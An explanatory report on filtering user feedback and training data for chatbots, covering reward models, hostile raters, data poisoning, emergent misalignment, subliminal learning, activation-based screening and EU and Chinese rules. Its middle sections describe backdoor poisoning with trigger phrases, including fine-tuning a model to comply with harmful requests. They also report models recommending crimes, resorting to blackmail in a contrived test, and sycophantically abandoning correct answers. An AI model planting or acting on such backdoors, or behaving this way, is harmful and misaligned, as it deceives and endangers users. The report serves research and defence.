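Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a reply was good. Trained on 94,428 user ratings, it was right 80.7% of the time. When they discarded all ratings from users who too often contradicted its predictions, accuracy rose to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 judgements by paid reviewers instead gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings to these gave 89.2%. Replacing the user ratings with a quarter as many paid judgements therefore improved accuracy about six times as much as filtering did. The difference is large, although the comparison somewhat favours the reviewers because they also decided which test answers were correct.

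The reward model then labelled the bot's replies, including the roughly 95% that users had not rated. The bot learned to imitate replies labelled good, and it learned from those labelled bad through a technique called Cringe loss. For each word in a bad reply, this technique picks another word to which the bot gave a high probability at that point and trains the bot to prefer it. If the bot had said "you are stupid", for example, training might make "right" more likely than "stupid" after "you are".

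In trials on a smaller version of the bot, the results depended heavily on the labels. The reward model rated 83.3% of that version's replies as good before the new training. Training it to imitate everything people had written to the bot lowered this to 79.0%. Training directly on users' thumbs raised it to 85.1%, while training on ratings from a reward model that had learned from those thumbs raised it to 89.5%. One explanation is that a reward model smooths out individual errors and false ratings, and also covers replies that nobody rated. With the best reward model and two rounds of training, the share reached 94.5%. These figures are partly circular, because a reward model both guided the training and scored the results.

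Training with the reward model improved the smaller version's conversation but not its safety. In the most hostile conversations, its share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Using unsafe replies as bad examples often made the bot incoherent, probably because it learned what to avoid but not what to say instead. The researchers then taught it a stock reply that changed the subject. This made nearly all its replies safe, but the bot used the stock reply almost everywhere, and the share of good replies fell to 39.7%. They fixed this by varying the wording to fit the topic and marking the stock reply as a bad example in harmless conversations. The bot then replied safely 99.6% of the time in the most hostile conversations, with 90.4% of its replies rated good.

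For the full-sized model, Xu and colleagues also left out replies labelled good if the user had sent unsafe messages in the conversation. Three rounds of training raised the share of replies that reviewers judged good from 85.3% to 94.4%. The public liked 3.47% of the new model's replies, compared with 2.12% of the old one's.

The reviewers' test used 213 conversations that had been harmless up to that point, so the main reported gain measures performance in ordinary conversation rather than resistance to attack. The paper also doesn't report results for a copy of the model trained without filtering by user. Judging by the tests of the reward model, the paid reviewers probably contributed much more than the filtering did.

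Meta has not always filtered data by user in its work since BlenderBot 3x. When Han and colleagues trained on users' heart reactions, for example, they left the data largely unfiltered and kept hostile examples in it.

### Working out who is paying attention

The SafetyMix filters compare a user's label with a model's guess at the right answer. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a method that does not require knowing which answer is better in any particular case. When a company asks a user to choose the better of two answers, it would take one from a strong model and the other from a weaker one, without telling the user which is which. Over many choices, a user who reads the answers should favour the strong model, while one who clicks at random will choose each model half the time.

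A user with attentiveness *η*, between 0 and 1, chooses the strong model's answer with probability ½ + *η*(*μ* − ½), where *μ* is the probability that a fully attentive user chooses it. If *μ* is 0.9 and each user makes 50 choices, a fully attentive user will choose the strong model about 45 times, one with an attentiveness of 0.5 about 35 times, and one who clicks at random about 25 times. The developer doesn't know in advance how attentive users are as a group, so the method alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and revising the estimate for the whole population, until the estimates settle. It then discards the choices of the least attentive users.

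Cai and Li tested filtering out inattentive users on 400 simulated users, who each made 50 choices between two answers. They trained a model on the choices and measured how often its answers beat those of the untrained version. Dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised this rate by between one and six percentage points. When more users were careless, dropping more of them helped, but dropping too many left too little data to learn from. The method also needs a clear gap between the models that produce the two answers. When the same model produced both, filtering did not raise the rate, although knowing exactly which users were attentive would have raised it from 59% to 67%.

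These users were careless, but none of them lied. Someone who always chose the worse answer would pick the strong model only about five times in 50, so the method would rank them as inattentive and rightly drop them. But a hostile user who chose honestly 49 times and lied once, on the subject they cared about, would look attentive. The method would also mistake someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter answers for a careless user.

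### When hostile users are in the majority

Consistent liars are informative, because a developer who knows that they lie can reverse what they say. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a training method that does this. The method learns a reward model together with a trust value for each person. The trust value rises if a person's preferences match the reward model, shrinks towards zero if they seem random, and turns negative if they are consistently opposite. The method reverses the preferences of people with negative trust values.

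Estimating raters' honesty from their ratings should work well when nine raters are honest and one always lies. If nine lie and only one is honest, the same calculation could treat the liars' view of what is good as correct and reverse the honest person's ratings. A developer cannot tell from the ratings alone which situation it is in.

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) studies bandits, which are programs that learn by making choices and seeing how good each one turns out to be. Here the program can judge its choices only from people's feedback. The paper proves that if hostile users form a majority in some situations, no method of combining that feedback can recover the truth there. The developer needs audits, meaning occasional independent checks of the true outcome. The paper also proves that audits are enough, provided that the program learns in which situations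 to trust people instead of giving each person a single trust score.

The number of audits needed depends on how complicated the pattern of lying is, not on how many lies people tell. The part of the program's total loss that depends on audits is inversely proportional to the square root of the audit rate, so halving it takes four times as many audits.

Hostile users are unlikely to be a majority of a popular chatbot's users, but they can easily be a majority of those who teach it about a narrow subject. When pupils in Ireland taught SimSimi insults about a classmate, they may have been the only people who had taught it anything about her. If so, a filter that looked for agreement among users would have found no disagreement. The subtle abuse in SafetyMix is similarly hard to filter, because false labels for it heavily outnumbered correct ones. The paid reviewers of BlenderBot 3's replies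 acted as auditors, and their judgements helped greatly, which fits the theory.

Filters that look for unusual users can also exclude honest ones. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tests several filters in federated learning, where participants train copies of a model on their own data and send in changes to its weights instead of messages. In a test with five honest participants and two hostile ones, an older filter called FoolsGold suppressed both attackers but also ignored one honest participant for most of the training. The paper's own filter, which looks at how groups of participants resemble one another, suppressed the attackers and kept all five honest participants. Seven participants are too few to show how often such a filter would exclude honest users of a product used by millions.

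### Feedback that looks wrong but is right

Even today's much stronger models may not reliably decide which user feedback to keep just by reading it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and had models repair them with and without a user's correction. They then took the cases where only the version made with the correction had fixed the error, and asked a strong model which version was better. The judge preferred the fixed version in only 54.6% of cases when a large model had done the repairs, compared with 80.9% when a small model had done them.

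The difference makes sense, because an error that a large model cannot fix without help is one that another large model will probably miss. A filter that trusts a model's judgement over the user's will therefore tend to reject corrections of mistakes that models miss, which are some of the most valuable corrections a developer can get. It may also lower the trust scores of expert users for sending them.

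A user's next message can help a classifier tell a chatbot's good replies from its bad ones. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), seeing that message raised a classifier's accuracy from about 75% to about 95% on conversations in which paid workers had explained what was wrong with bad replies. On real BlenderBot 3 conversations, where users did not have to explain what was wrong, its F1 score rose only from 0.65 to 0.71.

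Many real reactions say little about the quality of an answer, so a filter also has to identify the ones the system should not learn from. Kongsilp's stricter classifier, which seldom mistook politeness for success, does this in two steps. It first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, which rules out silence, sarcasm and thanks for trying. If the verdict is clear, it then checks whether it is favourable. Using a larger model does not solve this problem alone. The much larger model that labelled the training examples classified about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval, even though it had written them.

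Kongsilp's experiments also address whether mistakes build up over repeated training, which SafetyMix left open. Twenty copies of the shopping model learned from users' reactions. Seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended two weeks later with scores between 0 and 3 out of 100. The other thirteen all ended at 28 or above, except one that had never learned anything. A large company's model would be harder to disrupt because it would have far more lessons than the handful these copies had that night, but a developer starting with little feedback has reason to check the early rounds by hand.

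Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's feedback only where the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. This advice addresses mistaken feedback from trusted users, which trust scores cannot catch. For example, a customer with a good record may thank an agent for a booking that never went through, and a filter based on that record would keep the feedback.

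## What do training-data filters miss, and what do they cost?

Suppose a developer collects 1,000,000 messages from users, and 10% of them are abusive. A training filter catches 95% of the abusive messages and wrongly removes 2% of the rest. It removes 95,000 abusive messages and 18,000 harmless ones, and lets 5,000 abusive ones into training. This filter is good compared with the classifier tested on SimSimi's data, which missed about a fifth of the offensive items. The abusive messages it misses make up only about 0.56% of the remaining data. Whether they do harm depends more on what they have in common than on how many there are.

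### A few hundred documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few bad examples matter less as the good ones multiply. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reports a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

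One hundred poisoned documents had no effect. With 250, the attack worked on models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The models behaved normally when the trigger phrase was absent, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the fault.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which is closer to what developers do with user data. They used poisoned examples to teach a model to comply with harmful requests when a certain phrase was present. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

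The 250 documents all taught one response to one phrase. The 5,000 insults that get past the hypothetical filter are 20 times as many, but they come from unconnected people and teach nothing so specific. The danger comes from a group that sends consistent material and can test its messages against the filter until some get through. A developer's promise that its data are 99% clean therefore gives little assurance against data poisoning.

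Chat logs are harder to poison than web pages in one respect, because a chatbot's user writes only one side of a conversation, while the attackers in these experiments wrote whole documents. If the developer trains only on the model's answers, an attacker has to influence the model through ratings, as the single user in *LLM Hypnosis* did.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and did not test whether behaviours planted in early training survive the safety training that normally follows. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one planted behaviour, so a company that retrains often on mostly good data may erase some of what attackers taught the model.

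### Bad lessons on one subject can spread to others

A poisoned model does what the attacker's examples taught it. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to questions that weren't about code.

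In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance first suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice, which a filter is more likely to miss, did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice.

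Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. Acting more like a nasty character is an easy way to fit examples of bad advice, but the model then picks up that character's other habits too. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for inaccurate answers. Training on users' approval could in principle have a similar result if users often approved of wrong advice, though a grader that consistently rewards errors is a much stronger influence than users who are sometimes fooled.

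Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. By this measure, a remainder of 0.56% looks safe. A few hundred good examples were also enough to undo most of the damage, so the fault is easy to repair once someone notices it.

Harmful behaviour learned from training data can be hard to notice. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on 6,000 recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were for fish dishes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were fine. Mixing in good recipes kept the models' general misbehaviour down, but it reappeared when a question contained cues related to the poisoned recipes, and more often when those recipes made up a larger share.

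A modest share of the data was bad overall, but all of the data about fish was bad. A filter's mistakes also cluster, because a filter that doesn't recognise a piece of slang will miss it every time. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 missed messages concern one subject, about which users also sent 7,000 harmless messages. Then 30% of the training data on that subject is abusive, although the share for the whole set is still 0.56%. A developer should therefore measure what its filter misses separately for each subject.

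Who wrote the bad examples also seems to matter. Most of the harmful examples in these experiments came from language models. Wang and colleagues also tried flawed material that people had written without prompting, including insecure code from public projects and wrong answers to mathematics problems. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, less than 1% of the answers were misaligned. They do not rule out an effect from more malicious human writing. Still, chat logs contain both users' and models' words, and on this evidence developers have more reason to worry about a model's harmful answers than about the rude messages that prompted them.

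### Traits can pass through harmless-looking data

Filters depend on harmful training data looking harmful to somebody, but in subliminal learning the data look harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats far more often than it did before training. No filter that checks the lists could have caught this, because cats do not appear in them.

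The teacher model's fondness for cats slightly changes which numbers it picks, and a student model built in the same way can match those numbers most easily by changing in the same direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this account with tests of ten traits. Pushing a model internally towards a trait helped it predict text written under that trait's influence, most reliably when the same model had written the text.

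Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect largely requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Later work found that a shared origin greatly strengthens the effect in some experiments but is not strictly necessary. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student were trained on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that traits could pass between models that had begun with different weights, and between models of different sizes.

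Chat logs usually meet the condition because an earlier version of the model being trained wrote half of each log. Suppose a company withdraws a version that flatters people, deletes every flattering answer from its logs, and trains the next version on what is left. The remaining answers, even those about spreadsheets and pasta, might still pass on some of the tendency to flatter. Hostile users could not directly introduce a trait this way, since the model that writes the answers must already have it, but a fault they had once caused might return this way after a rollback.

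It is uncertain how likely this is in practice. *Beyond Owls* (2026) makes it more plausible, because its teacher model wrote ordinary answers to everyday instructions instead of lists of numbers. The teacher had been trained to count letters, and a student model trained on its answers became better at counting letters too. A control student, trained on answers from a model without the letter-counting training, stayed at the original 26.6% accuracy.

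Nief and colleagues, however, consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. It also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained to prefer wolves under Qwen's default prompt, mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with that prompt but only 12.9% without it, close to its 8.9% before training. On this evidence, Cursor, which adjusts all its model's weights, would be at less risk than a small company that uses LoRA.

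### Filters that examine the model's reaction

If reading the data is not enough, a developer can measure how the data affect the model. As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read so far. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that a character trait such as sycophancy corresponds to a direction in these numbers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can find this direction automatically from a plain description of the trait. They can then use it to monitor a model, correct it, or screen its training data.

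To screen a training example, the developer compares the answer in the example with the answer the model would have written itself:

score = *v* · (*a*<sub>example</sub> − *a*<sub>own</sub>)

Here *v* is the direction for the trait, each *a* is the model's average activation on one of the two answers, and the dot product measures how far their difference points along *v*. If the example's answer measures 7 for sycophancy and the model's own answer would measure 2, the score is 5, and training on the example will probably make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answer would also measure 7, the example teaches it little new. An ordinary filter would give the text the same rating in both cases. When Chen and colleagues tried the method on real chat logs, it flagged examples that ordinary filters had missed.

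Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *Concept Influence*. They applied it to OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote both sides and 2–3% of the content is toxic. Training a model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its score for "evil" answers from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. They then ranked the examples with a simpler version of the formula that leaves out the model's own answer. A model trained only on the safest 5% also scored 67 for following instructions, but 0.8 for evil answers.

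A developer can discard 95% of the data when teaching a raw model the general manner of an assistant, since almost any good conversation will do. But if the developer is training on user feedback to learn about rare mistakes, discarding that much would remove most of the examples it needs.

The simple version is also quick. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, so a million messages would take about 16 hours. A slower method, which estimates how each example would change the model's weights, took 1,170 seconds, which works out to nearly two weeks for a million, but it was more robust. When the bad examples were faulty solutions to school mathematics problems and the trait being screened for was evil, the quick version sometimes missed them completely, because arithmetic mistakes don't look evil even if training on many of them makes a model worse.

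Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces an existing fault in a model back to its training data. OLMo 2, an open model, had begun to comply with certain harmful requests after a stage of training on 378,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. The researchers compared the model's activations for its harmful answers with those for its earlier refusals, then searched for training pairs that pushed the model in the same direction. Many of the top-ranked pairs seemed to be mislabelled, with a harmful answer marked as better than a refusal.

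Removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs and training again reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics or following instructions. The researchers measured this reduction on real requests from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Scoring all the pairs cost about $30, while using a language model as a judge cost $500 and worked less well at this scale. Reversing the labels on the suspicious pairs instead of removing them reduced the harmful behaviour by 78%, but made the model slightly worse at mathematics.

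Activations can also serve as an early warning. Wang and colleagues found a feature of GPT-4o's activations that responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. It became noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the usual tests still showed no misalignment. But developers have to know which feature to watch, so they can't build a detector for a trait nobody has thought of, although Goodfire is working on ways to group the effects of training without naming them in advance.

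### When the fault is in no particular example

Goodfire's method worked because some of the pairs were bad. Blank, Ying and colleagues applied the same method to a different fault in OLMo 3, the next model in the series, but it hardly helped (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026).

Researchers asked models 1,000 quiz questions they could answer correctly, then objected with remarks such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before training on pairs of answers and 32% of the time afterwards, yet the training data contained no example of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn of conversation, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 of those, usually with good reason.

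The fault came from the models that had written the answers. In half the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred answer and a very small one had written the rejected answer. The large model was better in most ways, but it also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. OLMo 3 learned to resemble the large model rather than the small one, including in its tendency to give in. When the researchers swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate of giving in fell to 0.6%.

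Blank and colleagues trained 15 student models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The best predictor of a student's sycophancy was ln(*s*<sub>C</sub>/*s*<sub>R</sub>), where *s*<sub>C</sub> and *s*<sub>R</sub> are the rates at which the preferred and rejected teachers gave in. This value, which is zero when the two teachers are equally sycophantic, accounted for about three quarters of the variation among the students. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 answer pairs had little effect, because every pair contributed a little.

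Companies create similar data when they show users two answers and ask which is better. If the answers come from two versions of a model, and one version is both more capable and more eager to agree, users may mostly choose its answers for good reasons and still teach the next version to agree too much. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment, because users sometimes choose the other version's answer. In OLMo 3's other main set of pairs, a judge chose answers from a pool of 23 models, and training on those pairs alone produced less than half the increase. Drawing answers from many models is therefore a better precaution here than any filter.

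Deleting examples can fail even when a developer knows which ones matter. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* investigated a Gemini model that sometimes doubted the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The researchers trained a model on another Gemini model's answers to 10,000 prompts, and it picked up both habits. They then identified the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with answers from other models removed the doubts about the year, but deleting the prompts changed almost nothing. The researchers got the same results for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

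A plausible explanation is that deletion gives the model no example of what to do instead, so it picks up the old habit from the thousands of remaining answers from the same source, whereas a replacement teaches it a different behaviour. Google DeepMind took the results as evidence against subliminal learning because the two Gemini models had started from different weights. That argument is weaker now that *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* has found that the starting weights need not match.

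*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes researchers' attempt to stop a model from telling people "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling", but removing the 10% of documents that various methods identified as responsible for the habit did not reduce it. For most behaviours, these methods did no better than deleting documents at random. They did work well when the researchers had mixed a batch of harmful examples into good data.

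Filters are therefore much better at catching abuse from a hostile group than at catching a tendency to please people that the system learns from users. The abuse, like the batch of harmful examples, is distinct from everything around it, while the tendency to please, like "Your feelings are valid", is spread thinly over a great many acceptable answers.

### Whose harmless messages get removed

The hypothetical filter also discarded 18,000 harmless messages, 2% of all the harmless ones. This loss matters mainly because filters do not make their mistakes at random. Shin and colleagues' classifier for SimSimi, for example, treated "I'm gay" as moderately offensive.

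Older studies found that filters treat dialects very differently. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues examined a well-known collection of web text whose makers had removed any page containing a banned word. This removed about 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% in White-aligned English. Filtering by a list of words removes friendly greetings along with insults when both use the same word.

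Today's language models process whole sentences and may do better, but a developer cannot tell whether they do from an overall error rate. Suppose 50,000 of the 900,000 harmless messages are in a minority dialect, and the filter wrongly removes 12% of these and 1.4% of the others. It still discards about 18,000 harmless messages, or 2%, but dialect speakers wrote a third of those discarded and only 6% of all the harmless messages. To detect this disparity, the developer has to measure errors separately for each group, using labels from people who know how the group speaks.

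Judging users as well as messages can make the problem worse. If a filter repeatedly flags a person's ordinary way of speaking, their record looks like a hostile user's, and the developer may then discard everything they send, including their complaints about the chatbot. The next version then learns less about how to talk to people like them.

### What a model loses without bad examples

Filters also cause a problem when they correctly remove abuse, because a model that has seen little abuse is worse at recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models whose original training text had been filtered to different degrees. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic writing, but they were the worst at identifying toxic writing and generalised less well. A company that uses its own model to moderate conversations would therefore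 make its next filter worse by removing abuse from the training data.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues for keeping some toxic text in training data. As the share of toxic text rose, models became better at classifying it and represented toxicity more distinctly in their activations. These models produced more toxic writing at first, but standard methods for suppressing toxicity then worked better on them, apparently because of this more distinct representation. Too much toxic text, however, seemed to make toxicity harder to control again.

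This argument concerns the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of general text and the developer still has time to correct it. It doesn't justify leaving abuse in the last batch of user data before a release, and Wang and colleagues advise developers to check data near the end of training most carefully. It also may not apply to other faults, because both filtering studies looked at toxicity, which is fairly easy to define.

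Developers can often use bad examples in training without teaching the model to imitate them. BlenderBot 3x's developers used bad replies to train the chatbot away from them, and Goodfire got a better result from correcting labels than from deleting pairs. An even simpler option is available when a user swears at an assistant and it replies calmly and helpfully. The developer can keep the abuse as context and train the model to produce only the reply. A filter that deletes every conversation containing an insult loses some of the best available examples of how to answer an angry person.

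### Filtering means reading private conversations

A developer has to examine messages to filter them, and many people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Software can do most of the examining, but people have to check its decisions. At ten seconds each, checking the 113,000 messages flagged by the hypothetical filter would take about 314 hours, which a large company could easily afford. Users would lose more, because reviewers would read some of their most private messages. For example, the filter could flag a message in which a woman repeats her husband's threats and asks whether she should leave him.

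Finding what the filter missed intrudes on even more people. Only one in 177 of the remaining messages is abusive, so reviewers who sampled them at random would read about 176 harmless private messages for each abusive one. Methods based on activations can reduce this intrusion by directing reviewers to a small number of suspicious conversations. But the developer still has to keep the conversations long enough to examine them, and somebody has to read a few to find out what is wrong with them. A company may also handle private messages carelessly while it has them, as Lee Luda's users and the people whose messages it repeated discovered.

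Removing names before review only partly protects people, because a message can identify its author without containing a name. Removing names can also hide data poisoning, because each of an attacker's messages may look harmless until a reviewer sees that they came from the same few people.

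## What do regulators require of systems trained on user data?

South Korea's privacy regulator fined the maker of the chatbot Lee Luda for misusing people's messages, not for the bot's hateful replies. The European Union and China have since made rules about what systems learn. The EU's main rule applies from December 2027 and covers only systems classed as high-risk, which most chatbots are not. China already requires companies to clean and inspect the training data for companion chatbots, and it has a national standard for filtering the training data of generative AI in general.

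### Feedback loops and attacks under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a few practices and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems that decide university admissions or assess whether people can repay a loan, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces in full the two paragraphs that bear on learning from users. Under Article 15(4), a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise when it interacts with people. If the system continues to learn after release, its developer must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For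 example, a bank's system that learns only from the loans it approves may wrongly reject people from one district. It gets no data on whether they would have repaid, so further training cannot correct the mistake.

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the developer must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

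Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read Article 15(4) as covering unintentional causes and Article 15(5) as covering deliberate ones. They think the duty in Article 15(4) is stricter, perhaps because a developer has more control over its own system's faults than over attackers. Article 15(4) also calls for organisational measures, while Article 15(5) mentions only technical ones. Organisational measures could include having staff read a sample of users' feedback before each round of training.

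Nolte and colleagues read the duty about feedback loops as applying specifically to online learning. If they are right, a developer could avoid the duty by switching to batch retraining, although they add that feedback loops might still breach the general accuracy requirement. The duty's wording allows a broader reading, because a system that its developer retrains every night also continues to learn after release.

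### Would Article 15 cover another Tay?

Suppose a school uses a chatbot to grade pupils' work, which makes the chatbot a high-risk system, and the developer trains it on its conversations with pupils. A few pupils deliberately corrupt it by teaching it to insult a classmate, but they do so through accounts the school gave them.

Article 15(5) covers these pupils if "unauthorised" means having no permission to change how the system behaves, but not if it means having no permission to use the system. The broader meaning fits the paragraph better, because the paragraph also mentions data poisoning, and someone with an ordinary account may be able to poison a system that learns from its users. The developer could also argue that the pupils exploited no vulnerability, since they used the chatbot's learning as intended, but that would imply that a training process which accepts abuse about a child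 is not flawed.

Article 15(4) may cover the case anyway, because an insult is a fault that arose from interaction with people, and the paragraph contains no requirement that those people meant well. The duty about feedback loops fits less easily, because such a loop starts with the system's output, whereas the pupils started this abuse. It would become relevant if the chatbot's insults encouraged other pupils to join in and the developer then trained on their messages.

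Hostile users who have permission to use a system therefore probably fall under at least one of the two paragraphs, but the text does not make clear which. This matters because Nolte and colleagues read the two paragraphs as setting different standards.

Flattery is harder to bring under these rules. If the chatbot learns to praise wrong answers because pupils give it a thumbs up whenever it praises their work, nobody has attacked it. There is a feedback loop, but the praise may not count as "biased", especially if every pupil gets it. The general requirement of accuracy is more useful, since a grader that praises wrong answers is inaccurate. It would be less useful against a companion chatbot that tells a man he was right to walk out of his sister's wedding, because there is no agreed correct answer.

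### Monitoring, and a delayed start

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, following a written plan. One reason, according to the Act's explanatory Recital 155, is that monitoring helps developers deal sooner with risks from systems that keep learning. Developers must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health.

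The duty to monitor applies whether a fault came from an attack, a feedback loop or something else, but it protects people only if the developer measures the right things. OpenAI monitored early use of its GPT-4o update, but its earlier tests had not measured flattery.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as education and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The EU's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, and Spain has already published a guide to Article 15.

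A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore release a recruitment chatbot in November 2027 and retrain it on users' feedback every week for years. The chatbot's behaviour might change greatly while its design, in the ordinary sense, stayed the same. Unless regulators treat new weights as a design change, Article 15 might not apply to it.

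### What EU law asks of an ordinary chatbot today

Most chatbots are not high-risk under the EU AI Act, so Article 15 will not cover them even after 2027. The Act does require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must manage large-scale risks. Neither requirement specifically covers what a chatbot learns from its users.

The nearest thing to such a duty is a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. A system can fall under the ban even if its developer never intended it to produce such material. This happens if two conditions hold:

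- The system's design, training or features make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.
- The developer lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The explanatory text lists data cleaning, refusal training, output controls and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. If an image generator learned to make nude pictures of celebrities on request because users kept rewarding it for them, the developer could not excuse itself by blaming the users. The ban does not cover a chatbot that learns to praise Hitler.

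Older bans on manipulation have applied since February 2025. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, a commentary that compares Chinese and foreign rules, says they cover techniques that people cannot consciously detect and the knowing exploitation of weaknesses linked to age or mental condition. It argues that a companion designed to hook its users would clearly break the bans. It is less clear whether a model that learned to flatter from users' ratings would break them, because nobody designed it to flatter. The case against the developer would be stronger if the developer discovered the flattery and kept the model running because people liked it.

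To find out whether a filter wrongly discards more messages from one ethnic group than another, a developer may need to know users' ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects especially strictly. The 2026 regulation also lets developers of any AI system use such data to find and correct harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They may do so only if other data would not work, and must delete the data afterwards. The article that allows this states that it does not oblige anyone to carry out these checks, so the EU permits developers of ordinary chatbots to look for harmful feedback loops but does not require it.

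### China's rules for companion chatbots

China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the exclusions, which include customer service, work assistants and educational tools that offer no such interaction. The rules are aimed at products like Microsoft's XiaoIce, which its makers describe as an empathetic chatbot. A general chatbot that some people confide in is a borderline case.

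Article 11 of China's interim measures on human-like interactive AI services comes closer than anything in the AI Act to a direct duty to control what a system learns. According to a Japanese translation of the full text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), companies must clean and label their training data, guard against data poisoning and tampering, and inspect the data routinely. They must also make the data more varied and use methods such as negative sampling, which trains a model on examples of what to avoid. The article covers both the first stage of training and fine-tuning, which is when developers usually train on users' messages.

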